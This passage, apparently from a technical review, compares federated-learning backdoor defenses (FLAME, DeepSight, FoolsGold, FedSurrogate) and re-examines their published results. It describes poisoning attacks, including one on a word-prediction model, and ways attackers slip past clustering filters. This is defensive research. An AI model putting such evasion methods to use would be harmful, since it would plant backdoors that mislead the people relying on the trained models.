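The filter removes simple backdoors but misses complex ones, while clipping does the reverse. With three kinds of traffic, neither works well alone, but together they nearly eliminate the backdoor. This is good evidence that, at least over ten rounds, clipping can handle poisoned models that a filter lets through without adding noise as FLAME does.

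In other tests, the filter contributed less than the headline results suggest. On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, backdoor accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, but the filter accepted all 20 attackers. It also accepted every attacker in a test where each client had images of only one class. On one IoT device it accepted all 25 attackers, and backdoor accuracy was still 0%. Rieger and colleagues attribute that result to clipping and to clustering that separated honest models from poisoned ones. DeepSight averages the models in each cluster separately in the last round, so the result does not show whether a single shared model would also have resisted the backdoor.

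Detection also depended on how much of each attacker's data was poisoned. The filter missed all 25 attackers at 5% and six at 8% or 10%. Backdoor accuracy was 0% throughout, though such weak poisoning may have had little effect even without the defense.

An attacker who knows how DeepSight works could leave the last layer unchanged. Rieger and colleagues trained such models for up to 100,000 passes over the data and found that the backdoor did not take hold even in the attacker's own model. They also tried to make poisoned models harder to separate from honest ones by having 80 of the 200 clients poison between 5% and 20% of their data. The filter accepted 19 of the 80 attackers and rejected no honest clients, but the backdoor still failed.

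Combining several measures worked better than relying on one in these tests. On one device, clustering by cosine distance alone caught no attackers who had poisoned 10% of their data, while the combination caught all of them. On the Reddit word-prediction task, a filter that used only DDifs and rejected outliers also caught none. Rieger and colleagues explain that the honest models differed a lot and the poisoned ones were very similar, so the clustering wrongly identified the attackers as the majority.

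### FoolsGold: suspecting similar clients

FoolsGold uses this tendency of attackers to resemble each other to detect them. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* to defend against sybils, many fake clients under one attacker's control. Sybils share a goal, so over time their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients, who each have their own data. The paper's first version states this assumption about honest data explicitly and leaves backdoors out of scope. Later versions include backdoors, and the peer-reviewed version appeared as *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020).

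FoolsGold forms no clusters and gives each client a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Add up each client's updates over all rounds so far, and compute the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between every two sums. For deep networks, use only the last layer.
2. Let vᵢ be client i's highest similarity to any other client.
3. If client j has a higher maximum than client i, multiply i's similarity to j by vᵢ/vⱼ. This protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
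4. Set client i's score to one minus its highest remaining similarity, and divide all scores by the largest.
5. Push the scores toward 0 or 1. At the standard setting, a score below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.

If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to both, step 3 lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.09. The honest client ends up with full weight and the sybils with none.

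FoolsGold does not need sybils to be a minority, because each additional sybil gives it more evidence of similarity. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold assumes just one honest client, although Fung and colleagues also require honest data for every label. Their most extreme test had 990 sybils and ten honest clients, each of whom held MNIST images of a single digit. FoolsGold still stopped the sybils from making the model classify 1s as 7s. Without a defense, two sybils were enough to make the model misclassify 96% of 1s.

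FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, whose update has no other malicious update to resemble. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, a defense that removes the updates farthest from their neighbors. Sybils can also disguise their similarity by having one add random noise to its update and another subtract the same noise, which makes the two updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. This attack succeeded until FoolsGold compared only the parameters most important to the model's output. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough sybils can still succeed by sending poisoned updates only when the sybils' similarity is low.

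FoolsGold can also fail when honest clients are similar. Suppose nine honest clients have similarity 0.8 to each other, and a tenth client has similarity 0.4 to all of them. After step 3, the tenth client's similarity is 0.2 and its score is 0.8, while the others score 0.2. Dividing by the largest score gives 1 and 0.25, which step 5 turns into 1 and 0. The tenth client, which could be a lone attacker, then determines the whole update.

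Fung and colleagues tested honest clients with similar data, using ten honest clients and five sybils. Backdoor accuracy stayed below 1% even when all the honest clients drew from the same distribution. They attribute this to the randomness of training, which made the honest clients' updates differ. Each client computed its update from a small batch of examples, and the updates would probably differ less if clients trained for longer between rounds.

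### The filters on the same data

Rieger and colleagues compared all four filters on two tasks, listing FLAME under its earlier name, FLGuard. The word-prediction data are strongly non-IID, and the IoT data are partly IID. Each round had 100 clients, of whom 10 were malicious in word prediction and 25 in the IoT task. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of rejected clients:

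| Filter | Words: malicious (of 10) | Words: honest (of 90) | IoT: malicious (of 25) | IoT: honest (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auror | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| FLAME | 10 | 39 | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSight | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| FoolsGold | 10 | 0 | 18 | 37 |

FoolsGold made no mistakes on the word data, where honest clients differ from one another, but failed on the IoT data, where many are alike. Because of its threshold, Auror rejected no one on the word data, and on the IoT data it rejected 16 honest clients and no attackers. FLAME caught every attacker in both tasks but also rejected many honest clients. On the word data it kept 51 of 100 clients, the fewest its rule allows. DeepSight made no mistakes in either task, but its designers chose the tasks and the attack. The attack poisoned half of each malicious client's IoT data, well above the level below which DeepSight's filter starts to miss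 attackers.

The four filters rest on these assumptions:

| | Auror | FLAME | DeepSight | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Each parameter separately | Cosine distances between models | Last-layer changes and predictions | Directions of updates summed over rounds |
| Grouping | Two k-means clusters per parameter | One HDBSCAN majority cluster | Any number of HDBSCAN clusters | None |
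| Whom it rejects | Clients in the smaller cluster on over half of the indicative features | Clients outside the majority cluster | Clusters with at least a third of members suspicious | Clients very similar to another client (weight near 0) |
| Number of attackers | Fewer than half | Fewer than half in each round | Fewer than half | Two or more, with no upper limit if honest data cover every label |
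| Attackers' behavior | They share one goal and shift the same parameters | They stay farther from the honest majority than its longest link | They train on few labels and do not blend into honest clusters | They send similar updates |
| Honest clients' data | Similar enough to stay within the threshold | Similar enough for a majority to link up first | Varied labels within most clients; several groups allowed | Different from client to client |

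## The FLAME authors' experiments

In experiments that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022, FLAME stopped nearly every backdoor as long as attackers were a minority. Most of these tests used filtering, clipping and noise together. The filter alone performed much worse. On two of the three main tasks, most of the clients it rejected were honest, and one attack got every malicious client past it.

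### The three tasks

For word prediction, each Reddit user with 150 to 500 posts in November 2017 is a client. This gives 80,000 clients with 298 to 32,660 words each. The attacker picks a sentence and the word that the model should predict after it. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wants the model to label one class of images as another, such as cats as airplanes. In the IoT task, the model learns the normal traffic of a device such as a camera or a weather station. The attacker wants it to accept traffic from the Mirai malware. Each IoT client has three hours of traffic, about 2,000 to 3,000 packets.

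| Task | Model | Clients per round | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (Reddit) | LSTM, 20 million parameters | 100 | 10 |
| Images (CIFAR-10) | Small ResNet-18, 2.7 million parameters | 100 | 20 |
| IoT traffic | GRU, 507,000 parameters | 100 | 25 |

LSTMs and GRUs are neural networks for sequences, and ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier. The client counts for the word-prediction and IoT-traffic experiments come from an early version of the paper. Individual IoT experiments used 5 to 200 clients.

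Nguyen and colleagues ran the attacks with code from the attacks' designers but reimplemented the competing defenses themselves.

### Results of the full defense

The researchers tested four attacks besides constrain-and-scale. The distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger among several malicious clients. The Edge-Case attack plants a backdoor on unusual inputs, and the PGD attack keeps the poisoned model within a set distance of the global model. The untargeted attack is meant only to make the model perform badly. The table gives percentages without a defense and with FLAME.

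| Attack | Data | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100 → 0 | 22.6 → 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9 → 0 | 89.8 → 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale | IoT traffic | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99.8 |
| Distributed backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 → 3.2 | 57.4 → 76.2 |
| Edge-Case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 → 4.0 | 84.3 → 79.3 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1 → 0.5 | 68.8 → 65.1 |
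| Untargeted | CIFAR-10 | – | 46.7 → 91.3 |

The highest backdoor accuracy under FLAME is 4.0%. The distributed attack reaches 3.2%, close to the 2.2% that the early version gives for the model before any attack. The same attack reached 99.3% on the MNIST digits and 97.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, but FLAME kept backdoor accuracy at the pre-attack levels of 0.5% and 0.1%.

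Nguyen and colleagues state that main-task accuracy falls by less than 0.4% in all experiments. Compared with no defense, this is true under the constrain-and-scale attack, but accuracy fell by 5 percentage points under the Edge-Case attack and by 3.7 under PGD.

They also varied the backdoor. FLAME stopped five backdoors in word prediction, 90 on CIFAR-10, which is the number of ways to relabel one of ten classes as another, and 13 kinds of Mirai attack on the IoT data. These tests cover a broad range of attacker goals but provide less evidence about how an attacker might hide the poisoned models, since the early version used one method, constrain-and-scale, for all 13 Mirai attacks.

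### Comparison with other defenses

The comparison includes Auror, FoolsGold and four other defenses. Krum keeps only the model closest to its neighbors. Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA) rejects models based on their similarity to the combined model. The median defense sets each parameter to the median of the clients' values, and the fourth clips updates and adds noise without filtering. The comparison tests every defense against the constrain-and-scale attack. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy followed by main-task accuracy, in percent.

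| Defense | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | IoT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7 | – / 92.2 | – / 100 |
| No defense | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| Auror | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| AFA | 100 / 22.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 87.4 |
| Median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
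| Clipping and noise | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

FLAME is the only defense that does well on all three tasks, but FoolsGold matches it on Reddit, with slightly higher accuracy, and AFA matches it on CIFAR-10 to within 0.2 points. The median also removes every backdoor, but it lowers main-task accuracy to 50.1% on CIFAR-10. On Reddit, it loses almost no accuracy.

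On CIFAR-10, Krum, Auror and FoolsGold did worse than no defense. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these filters remove many honest models and too few poisoned ones, so poisoned models make up a larger share of those that remain. A later test shows that the same thing can happen with FLAME's own filter.

The simpler combination with k-means left backdoor accuracy at 51.9% and main-task accuracy at 60.2% on CIFAR-10, but it used much stronger noise than FLAME relative to the clipping bound. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for a clipping bound of 1.0, which is ten times FLAME's ratio on images. For a model with 2.7 million parameters, the server adds a random vector about 16 times as long as the longest update it allows, compared with 1.6 times for FLAME. That could explain much of the lost accuracy. It doesn't explain why the backdoor survived, which may be because k-means kept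 poisoned models. A fairer test would have used the same ratio of noise to clipping bound for both versions.

### How many rejected clients were honest

To judge the filter, Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" and a "true negative rate", but they define both in an unusual way. In most fields, the true positive rate is the share of attackers that a filter catches. In the FLAME paper it is

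TP / (TP + FP)

where TP is the number of malicious clients rejected and FP the number of honest clients rejected. This is the share of rejected clients that were malicious, usually called precision. Their true negative rate is the share of admitted clients that were honest.

Krum's results confirm that the table of filter results uses these definitions. On Reddit, Krum kept only one of the 100 models, and that model was poisoned, so the 99 clients it rejected included nine of the ten attackers. The usual true positive rate would be 90%, but the table gives 9.1%, which is nine attackers out of 99 rejected clients.

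For FLAME's filter under the constrain-and-scale attack, the values mean the following:

| | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | IoT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected clients that were malicious | 22.2% | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Rejected clients that were honest | 77.8% | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| Admitted clients that were honest | 100% | 86.2% | 100% |

The filter rejected every attacker on Reddit and the IoT data. Its precision on Reddit was low because it also rejected honest clients. If 10% of the Reddit clients were malicious, as in the early version, FLAME rejected 45% of all clients, and its false-positive rate was 39%. On the IoT data, where 25% of clients were malicious, the false-positive rate was 23%.

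Much of this follows from the majority rule. A filter that rejects nearly half the clients when only a tenth are malicious can't have a precision much above 20%, even if it catches every attacker. FoolsGold doesn't have this limit, and on the Reddit dataset it rejected all the attackers and no benign clients. AFA did the same on CIFAR-10.

For the IoT data, the shares for FLAME, Auror and FoolsGold match the client counts in the DeepSight paper to the decimal. Several people worked on both papers, so the figures probably come from the same runs.

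The filter did poorly on CIFAR-10. About 14% of the clients it admitted were malicious, compared with 24% of those it rejected, so rejection was only weak evidence that a client was malicious. The full defense still reduced backdoor accuracy to zero, but so did clipping and noise without the filter, although they lowered main-task accuracy more. This result therefore shows little about what the filter contributed.

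The CIFAR-10 shares can't safely be converted into numbers of clients because the table is inconsistent. Auror and FoolsGold rejected no attackers on CIFAR-10, and 10% of the clients they admitted were malicious, so at most 10% of all clients were. FLAME's results imply that at least 13.8% were. The paper gives 20% in its description of the setup, but that doesn't fit either. A filter that rejects fewer than half the clients would then need a higher malicious share than the table reports in at least one group, the admitted or the rejected clients. Unless the paper averaged over very different rounds, the defenses did not face the same mix of clients.

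### Strong and weak poisoning

The early version of the paper has two experiments that test the filter separately from the later steps. In one, Nguyen and colleagues varied how much of each attacker's IoT data was poisoned. Above 13%, the filter identified the poisoned models reliably. Below that, the poisoned models were too similar to the honest ones for the filter to be effective. Clipping and noise removed the backdoor at these low levels but became less effective as the poisoned share rose. With all three steps together, backdoor accuracy stayed close to zero over the whole range.

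In this setting, no intermediate strength appeared at which poisoned models passed the filter and still did harm. This result supports the division of labor the designers intended.

The other experiment covers the different kinds of Mirai attack, with 25 malicious clients out of 100 and half of each one's data poisoned. Five rounds of the attack without a defense gave a backdoor accuracy of 100%. These are some of the results with parts of FLAME switched off:

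| Mirai attack | Clipping and noise only | Filter only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYN | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| HTTP | 24.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ACK | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| STOMP | 95.0% | 100% | 0% |

Clipping and noise are not enough against poisoning this strong, and the filter provides most of the protection. The exception is the STOMP attack, which neither the filter nor the combination of clipping and noise stopped alone. Perhaps the filter removed enough of the poisoned models for clipping and noise to counter the rest, as happened with DeepSight's filter and clipping when a backdoor covered several kinds of traffic.

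### An attack that passed the filter

Nguyen and colleagues tested what they call a model-alignment attack, in which the malicious clients varied the strength of their poisoning so that no clear gap separated their models from those of honest clients. The test used IoT traffic and 200 clients, 80 of them malicious.

| | Filter only | Full defense |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Main-task accuracy | 92.0% | 100% |
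| Rejected clients that were malicious | 0% | 5.68% |
| Admitted clients that were honest | 33.04% | 33.33% |

The number of admitted clients follows from the figures for the filter alone. None of the rejected clients were malicious, so all 80 attackers got in. If h honest clients also got in, then

h / (h + 80) = 0.3304

which gives h ≈ 39. The filter therefore admitted about 119 clients and rejected about 80 of the 120 honest ones, a false-positive rate of about 67%.

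The percentages fit whole numbers of clients only if the paper swapped the two values in the last row. With the filter alone, 40 of the 120 admitted clients would then be honest (33.33%). With the full defense, five of the 88 rejected clients would be malicious (5.68%), and 37 of the 112 admitted clients would be honest (33.04%). The swap makes little difference to the interpretation.

The filter failed completely, raising the share of malicious models from 40% to 67%. The server would have had a better mix if it had accepted every model. The result is also an example of the mixed majority that can form when attackers lie close to some of the honest clients. DeepSight's filter did much better in a similar test, admitting only 19 of 80 attackers.

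This test is the paper's best evidence for clipping and noise. The backdoor worked perfectly when the server used only the filter, so the attack was strong enough to test the other two steps. When the server added clipping and noise, the backdoor failed completely, even though about two thirds of the averaged models were poisoned. Main-task accuracy also rose by 8 points, so clipping and noise appear to have repaired other damage as well.

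Nguyen and colleagues explain that poisoned models lose much of their impact when attackers keep them close to honest ones, and that the noise then removes the rest. The first claim fits their finding that the later steps can handle weak poisoning. But the table doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of clipping, and it has no result for the two without the filter. Without it, a smaller share of the models would have been poisoned, so the filter probably made the poisoning harder to remove. This was one attack on one kind of data, so it's unclear how much stronger the poisoning could be and still get past the filter in this way.

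They also tested attackers who add random noise to their models to disrupt the clustering. At a noise level that changed the cosine distances without weakening the backdoor, FLAME kept backdoor accuracy at 0% and main-task accuracy at 100%.

### Several backdoors at once

Nguyen and colleagues chose HDBSCAN over k-means mainly to resist several simultaneous backdoors. They tested this on IoT traffic with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. They divided the attackers evenly among one, two, four or eight backdoors, which left as few as five clients for each. Backdoor accuracy was 0% in every case, the filter admitted no attackers, and 95.2% of the clients it rejected were malicious. FLAME also stopped the attack when each of the 40 malicious clients tried to plant four backdoors.

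The precision is far higher than the 22.2% on Reddit, but the larger number of attackers explains part of the difference. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, FLAME can reject at most nine honest clients if it rejects all the attackers, so its precision can't fall below 82%. The paper also says that 95.2% applies to a run with no backdoors, which is impossible because precision without malicious clients can only be zero or undefined.

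This test and the alignment test both used IoT traffic with 40% of clients malicious. The filter excluded every attacker in this test but none in the alignment test, because the alignment attack removed the gap between honest and poisoned models.

### Malicious shares from 25% to 60%

Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% on all three tasks to find where the honest-majority assumption breaks. They report that below 50%, FLAME admitted only honest clients and backdoor accuracy was 0%. Above 50%, the defense failed, as its design implies, although on CIFAR-10 the filter still rejected a minority of the poisoned models because they differed from one another.

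When exactly 50% of the clients were malicious, FLAME accepted every model, and the paper reports a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%. These values conflict with the paper's definitions. The paper defines the true negative rate as the share of accepted clients that are honest, which here is 50%. The true positive rate is undefined because the server rejected no clients. The reported values fit the usual definitions, since the filter caught 0% of the attackers and accepted 100% of the honest clients.

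This ambiguity also affects the results below 50%. Under the paper's definition, a true negative rate of 100% means that no attacker got past the filter, while under the usual definition it means that the filter rejected no honest client. Nguyen and colleagues clearly intend the first meaning, and a backdoor accuracy of 0% is consistent with it. But a reader who applies the usual definition to the curves would conclude that FLAME has no false positives, which the precision figures contradict.

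The CIFAR-10 results are also hard to reconcile with each other. In this test, the filter admitted only honest clients at every share of malicious clients below 50%, but in the table of filter results, 14% of the admitted clients were malicious. The paper also explains AFA's success on CIFAR-10 by saying that the clients' data are highly IID, but explains the behavior above 50% by saying that they are non-IID.

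The early version also varied the number of IoT clients from five to 100, keeping the malicious share at 25%. Precision was stable with more clients but fluctuated with few, because a single wrongly rejected client then changes it a lot.

### Non-IID data

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of uneven data on CIFAR-10 by dividing the clients into ten groups, one for each image class. A fixed share of each client's images came from its group's class, and the rest were chosen at random. At a share of 0% the data are IID, and at 100% each client has images of only one class.

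Against constrain-and-scale, backdoor accuracy was 0% at every setting. The filter admitted only honest clients when the data were fairly even, but missed the poisoned models when the data were very uneven. Main-task accuracy fell slightly, from 91.9% at a share of 60% to 91.0% at 100%. FLAME also stopped a combination of the Edge-Case and PGD attacks at every degree of unevenness tested, with the data split by a Dirichlet distribution instead.

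The FLAME authors attribute the small loss of accuracy to stronger noise, which they say FLAME applies because the filter missed some poisoned models. But missing poisoned models can't strengthen the noise, since the noise level depends on the median update length and not on what the filter detects. If the noise did increase, the median update must have been longer, perhaps because training on data from a single class moves a client's model further from the global model.

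The early version instead reported that the filter performed the same at every degree of unevenness. It admitted only honest clients, and 40.81% of those it rejected were malicious. Since 20% of all clients were malicious, FLAME must have rejected 49% of all clients, the most that its rule allows for 100 clients. The final paper's finding that the filter fails on very uneven data is more plausible, since honest models differ more from each other when the data is very uneven.

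The main-task results come from a single round, when the model had almost finished learning. Nguyen and colleagues note that this is why filtering errors reduced accuracy so little. A filter that repeatedly rejects clients with unusual data could do more harm earlier in training, when the model still has to learn from those clients.

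## Independent tests and the replication dispute

FLAME's designers measured backdoor accuracies of 4% or less under the full defense. Four other groups later tested FLAME on image classifiers, and their results range from almost 0% to 100%. Dao and colleagues tested it in their benchmark, BackFed. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025, *FedBAP*), Gai and colleagues, and Abacha and colleagues each used it as a baseline for their own defense.

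| Study | Clients per round | Malicious clients | Data split | Backdoor accuracy under FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 10% | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 49.6–100% |
| Yan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 10% | IID | 0.5–90.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 10% | Mildly non-IID | 0.6–100% |
| Gai and colleagues | Not stated (100 in total) | 20–40% where stated | Strongly non-IID | 0.6–38.0% |
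| Abacha and colleagues | 20 of 20 | 20% | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 0.1–2.1% |

None of the four groups says whether its tests included FLAME's clipping and noise. Yan, Gai, Abacha and their colleagues all mention noise or differential privacy when they describe FLAME, which suggests that their tests included noise. Dao and colleagues class FLAME as an anomaly detector and describe mainly its filter. A high backdoor accuracy is evidence against the whole defense only if the test used both clipping and noise.

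### BackFed

Dao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds without attackers. They continued for 300 rounds with the defense on, then let the attackers poison their updates for another 300. An attacker took part only when the server happened to pick it, and poisoned about a third of the images in each training batch. The table gives averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A3FL and IBA are newer attacks whose triggers adapt to the model.

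| Attack | Backdoor accuracy, no defense | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME | Attackers rejected | Rejected clients that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 84.2% | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Distributed | 37.8% | 49.6% | 35.6% | 11.7% |
| Edge-Case | 46.6% | 58.0% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 99.6% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 11.1% | 4.1% |

The filter did worse than rejecting clients at random. Dao and colleagues computed the last two columns only for rounds with at least one attacker, which have an average of 1.5 attackers among their ten clients. With random rejection, about 15% of the rejected clients would have been malicious. For the fixed trigger, the two rates together imply that FLAME rejected about four clients per round, the most its majority rule allows. It rejected nearly half of the honest clients but only a ninth of the attackers, so the share of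 poisoned models rose from 15% before filtering to about 23% afterward.

Rounds whose small samples lacked an honest majority can't explain this, because they almost never occur when 10% of clients are malicious. The attackers' similarity to each other can't explain it either, since about 60% of the rounds with attackers had only one.

On the same task, Multi-Krum removed 83% of the attackers and brought backdoor accuracy for the fixed trigger down to 12.2%, though Dao and colleagues gave it an advantage by telling it how many attackers were in each round. Multi-Krum ranks updates by Euclidean distance, so most of the poisoned updates must have been outliers by that measure. Clustering whole models by cosine distance is nearly the same as clustering updates by Euclidean distance, so it should have caught many of them too. This suggests that the BackFed version of FLAME compares only the directions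 of updates or contains an error. Dao and colleagues warn that their code may have errors, citing FLAME's sensitivity to its clustering settings and to numerical instability as an example.

The comparison with no defense may make FLAME look more harmful than it was. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate, the fraction of the average update that the server applies, to 0.1 for methods that use one. They found that a higher rate raises backdoor accuracy during an attack. FLAME as published applies the whole average. If it did so in their tests while the undefended server used 0.1, part of the difference comes from the learning rate.

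The 100% for IBA is weak evidence about FLAME in particular, because all six detectors in the comparison scored 100%, including Multi-Krum, which removed 82% of the attackers. Dao and colleagues observed that backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as high as 60% before the attackers had poisoned any model, and a filter for client updates cannot prevent that part of the effect.

On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer, the server picked 30 of 3,550 clients per round. FLAME's filter caught 69% of attackers in the fixed-trigger attack, 79% in the distributed attack and 63% in A3FL, but only 7% in the Edge-Case attack and 1% in IBA. In rounds without attackers, it wrongly rejected 39.3% of clients. The majority rule allows at most 14 rejections among 30 clients, or 46.7%. Dao and colleagues do not report FLAME's backdoor accuracy on this dataset.

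### FedBAP: the same code on two data splits

Yan and colleagues tested FLAME on both IID and non-IID data, with the same clients, attacks and code. Training ran for 200 rounds, and the attackers poisoned half their data. BadNets uses a fixed trigger, and LP targets only a few layers of the network. Each cell shows backdoor accuracy without a defense and then with FLAME, averaged over the last 20 rounds.

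| Data and model | Attack | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 99.1 → 3.5% | 97.9 → 93.4% |
| | LP | 95.5 → 89.6% | 91.3 → 95.6% |
| | A3FL | 100 → 3.9% | 100 → 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | BadNets | 83.9 → 4.0% | 60.2 → 79.2% |
| | LP | 94.0 → 90.1% | 85.1 → 71.5% |
| | A3FL | 100 → 3.4% | 100 → 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 98.2 → 0.5% | 98.5 → 0.6% |
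| | LP | 89.0 → 81.2% | 76.6 → 86.7% |
| | A3FL | 100 → 0.9% | 100 → 1.3% |

On CIFAR-10, FLAME succeeds against BadNets and A3FL when the data are IID but fails against both when the data are non-IID, with both network architectures. The non-IID split was mild, at 0.9 on Yan and colleagues' scale, where 1.0 means IID. Without a defense, the ResNet-18's main-task accuracy under BadNets was 85.8%, compared with 87.3% on IID data. A difference between clients that barely affects ordinary training can therefore be enough to make FLAME fail. This is strong evidence against Nguyen and colleagues' claim that FLAME makes no specific assumption about the data.

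The CIFAR-100 results don't fit this pattern. FLAME stopped BadNets and A3FL on both splits, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Their non-IID table also contains errors. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, it lists FLAME's highest backdoor accuracy in the last 20 rounds as 49.07% and the average over the same rounds as 0.56%. One round at 49.07% would raise the average to at least 2.45%. The main-task accuracy in that column is also 49.07%, so the backdoor maximum is probably a copying error. The average may still be correct, but the CIFAR-100 results need some caution.

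LP got past FLAME in all six settings, including the three with IID data, so differences between honest clients can't be the main reason it succeeded. The result fits the argument that a distance computed over the whole model dilutes a backdoor concentrated in a small part of the network. It also suggests that clipping and noise were either not applied or not enough.

Yan and colleagues took their FLAME code from the designers of LP, not from FLAME's own designers. The code held BadNets and A3FL below 5% on IID data, so it worked at least partly, but it could still differ from the published method in ways that matter only when honest clients' updates are more spread out.

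In a further test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, 30% of the clients were malicious and backdoor accuracy under FLAME was between 96% and 100%. This is weaker evidence against the clustering itself because, if the server again drew ten clients per round, attackers would have broken the majority condition in about 14% of rounds.

### Five honest clients out of sixteen

Abacha and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result. They used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in each of the 100 rounds. The attackers poisoned 30% of their data. FLAME's average backdoor accuracy over three attacks was 0.1% on MNIST, 0.2% on Fashion-MNIST, 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Without a defense, the averages ranged from 77% to nearly 100%. FLAME rejected at least 99.8% of the attackers in every test, so these results provide little evidence about clipping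 and noise.

The filter also rejected many honest clients. Abacha and colleagues advertise a false-positive rate below 10% for their own defense, FedSurrogate, against 31–32% for the nearest comparably effective baseline. Their detection results show that this baseline is FLAME, with rates between 31.4% and 32.0% across four datasets and three attacks. (Their text at one point attributes a rate above 48% to FLAME, apparently because it lists two defenses in the wrong order.)

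A rate that hardly changes from MNIST to CIFAR-100 is unlikely to depend much on the data. It follows from the majority rule. With 20 clients, the smallest cluster FLAME can keep has 11 members. If it keeps 11 honest clients and rejects all four attackers, it also rejects the other five of the 16 honest clients:

5 / 16 = 31.25%

So FLAME kept a bare majority of clients in almost every round, however similar the honest clients were. The 31–32% exclusion rate for honest clients depends on the share of attackers. With two attackers instead of four, the same cluster of 11 would exclude seven of 18 honest clients, or 39%.

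### How FedSurrogate changes the filter

FedSurrogate keeps FLAME's minimum cluster size, but it restricts the clustering to selected layers and corrects the result afterwards.

1. For each layer, the server computes the average cosine distance between all pairs of client updates. It selects the five layers with the largest averages, runs HDBSCAN on those alone, and provisionally trusts the cluster that contains more than half the clients.
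2. The server gives every client an alignment score, which compares how the client's parameters deviate from the average with the direction of the average update. It uses a fixed set of middle and late layers and averages each client's scores over the rounds. Trusted clients with outlying scores become suspects, and some suspects return to the trusted group.
3. For each remaining suspect, the server finds the most similar trusted client and copies that client's version of the five selected layers into the suspect's model. It keeps the suspect's other layers.
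4. The server averages all the models. Clients from the trusted cluster have weight 1, rescued clients 0.7 and repaired models 0.3.

Suppose the server trusts all 16 honest clients and repairs the four attackers' models. At a weight of 0.3 each, the repaired models have a combined weight of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 out of 17.2, or 7% of the average. If a suspect is honest, the global model still learns something from the other layers of that client's model.

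FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of honest clients as malicious, or at most 1.5 of 16 on average, compared with five for FLAME. It caught 98.8% to 100% of the attackers. Backdoor accuracy was about the same as under FLAME, at 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100, but main-task accuracy was 4.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 points higher on CIFAR-100. Of FedSurrogate's components, the step that rescues honest suspects added the most accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 1.6 points.

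It also resisted LP, with backdoor accuracy of 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100, though the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4%. These results support clustering on selected layers, but Abacha and colleagues did not test FLAME against LP in the same setup.

It is less clear how layer selection contributes. Among 20 clients with four attackers, 120 of the 190 pairs consist of two honest clients, so a layer can rank high simply because honest clients with different data produce different updates there. The network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also has only four layers, so choosing five selects the whole network unless weights and biases count as separate layers.

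The rescue rule happens to suit the standard test well. A suspect returns to the trusted group if its score is no higher than a fixed cap and no higher than the median score of all suspects. If the first step keeps 11 of the 20 clients, as FLAME did, the nine suspects are four malicious clients and five honest ones. The median is the fifth-lowest score, so the rule can rescue at most five suspects, barring ties. If the honest suspects have the lowest scores, it can rescue all of them and no attackers. But if nobody attacks, all nine suspects are honest, and the rule still treats at least four of them, a fifth of all clients, as malicious. Abacha and colleagues also varied the share of attackers, but for those tests they report only backdoor and main-task accuracy, not false positives.

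The false-positive rate also calls for caution because it depends on the cap. On CIFAR-10, it was 24.7% with a cap of 0.1 and 3.7% with the chosen cap of 0.4. Abacha and colleagues could select the cap because they knew which clients were malicious, while a server would have to guess. They write that honest clients have high alignment scores, but their algorithm rescues clients with low ones, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the published code.

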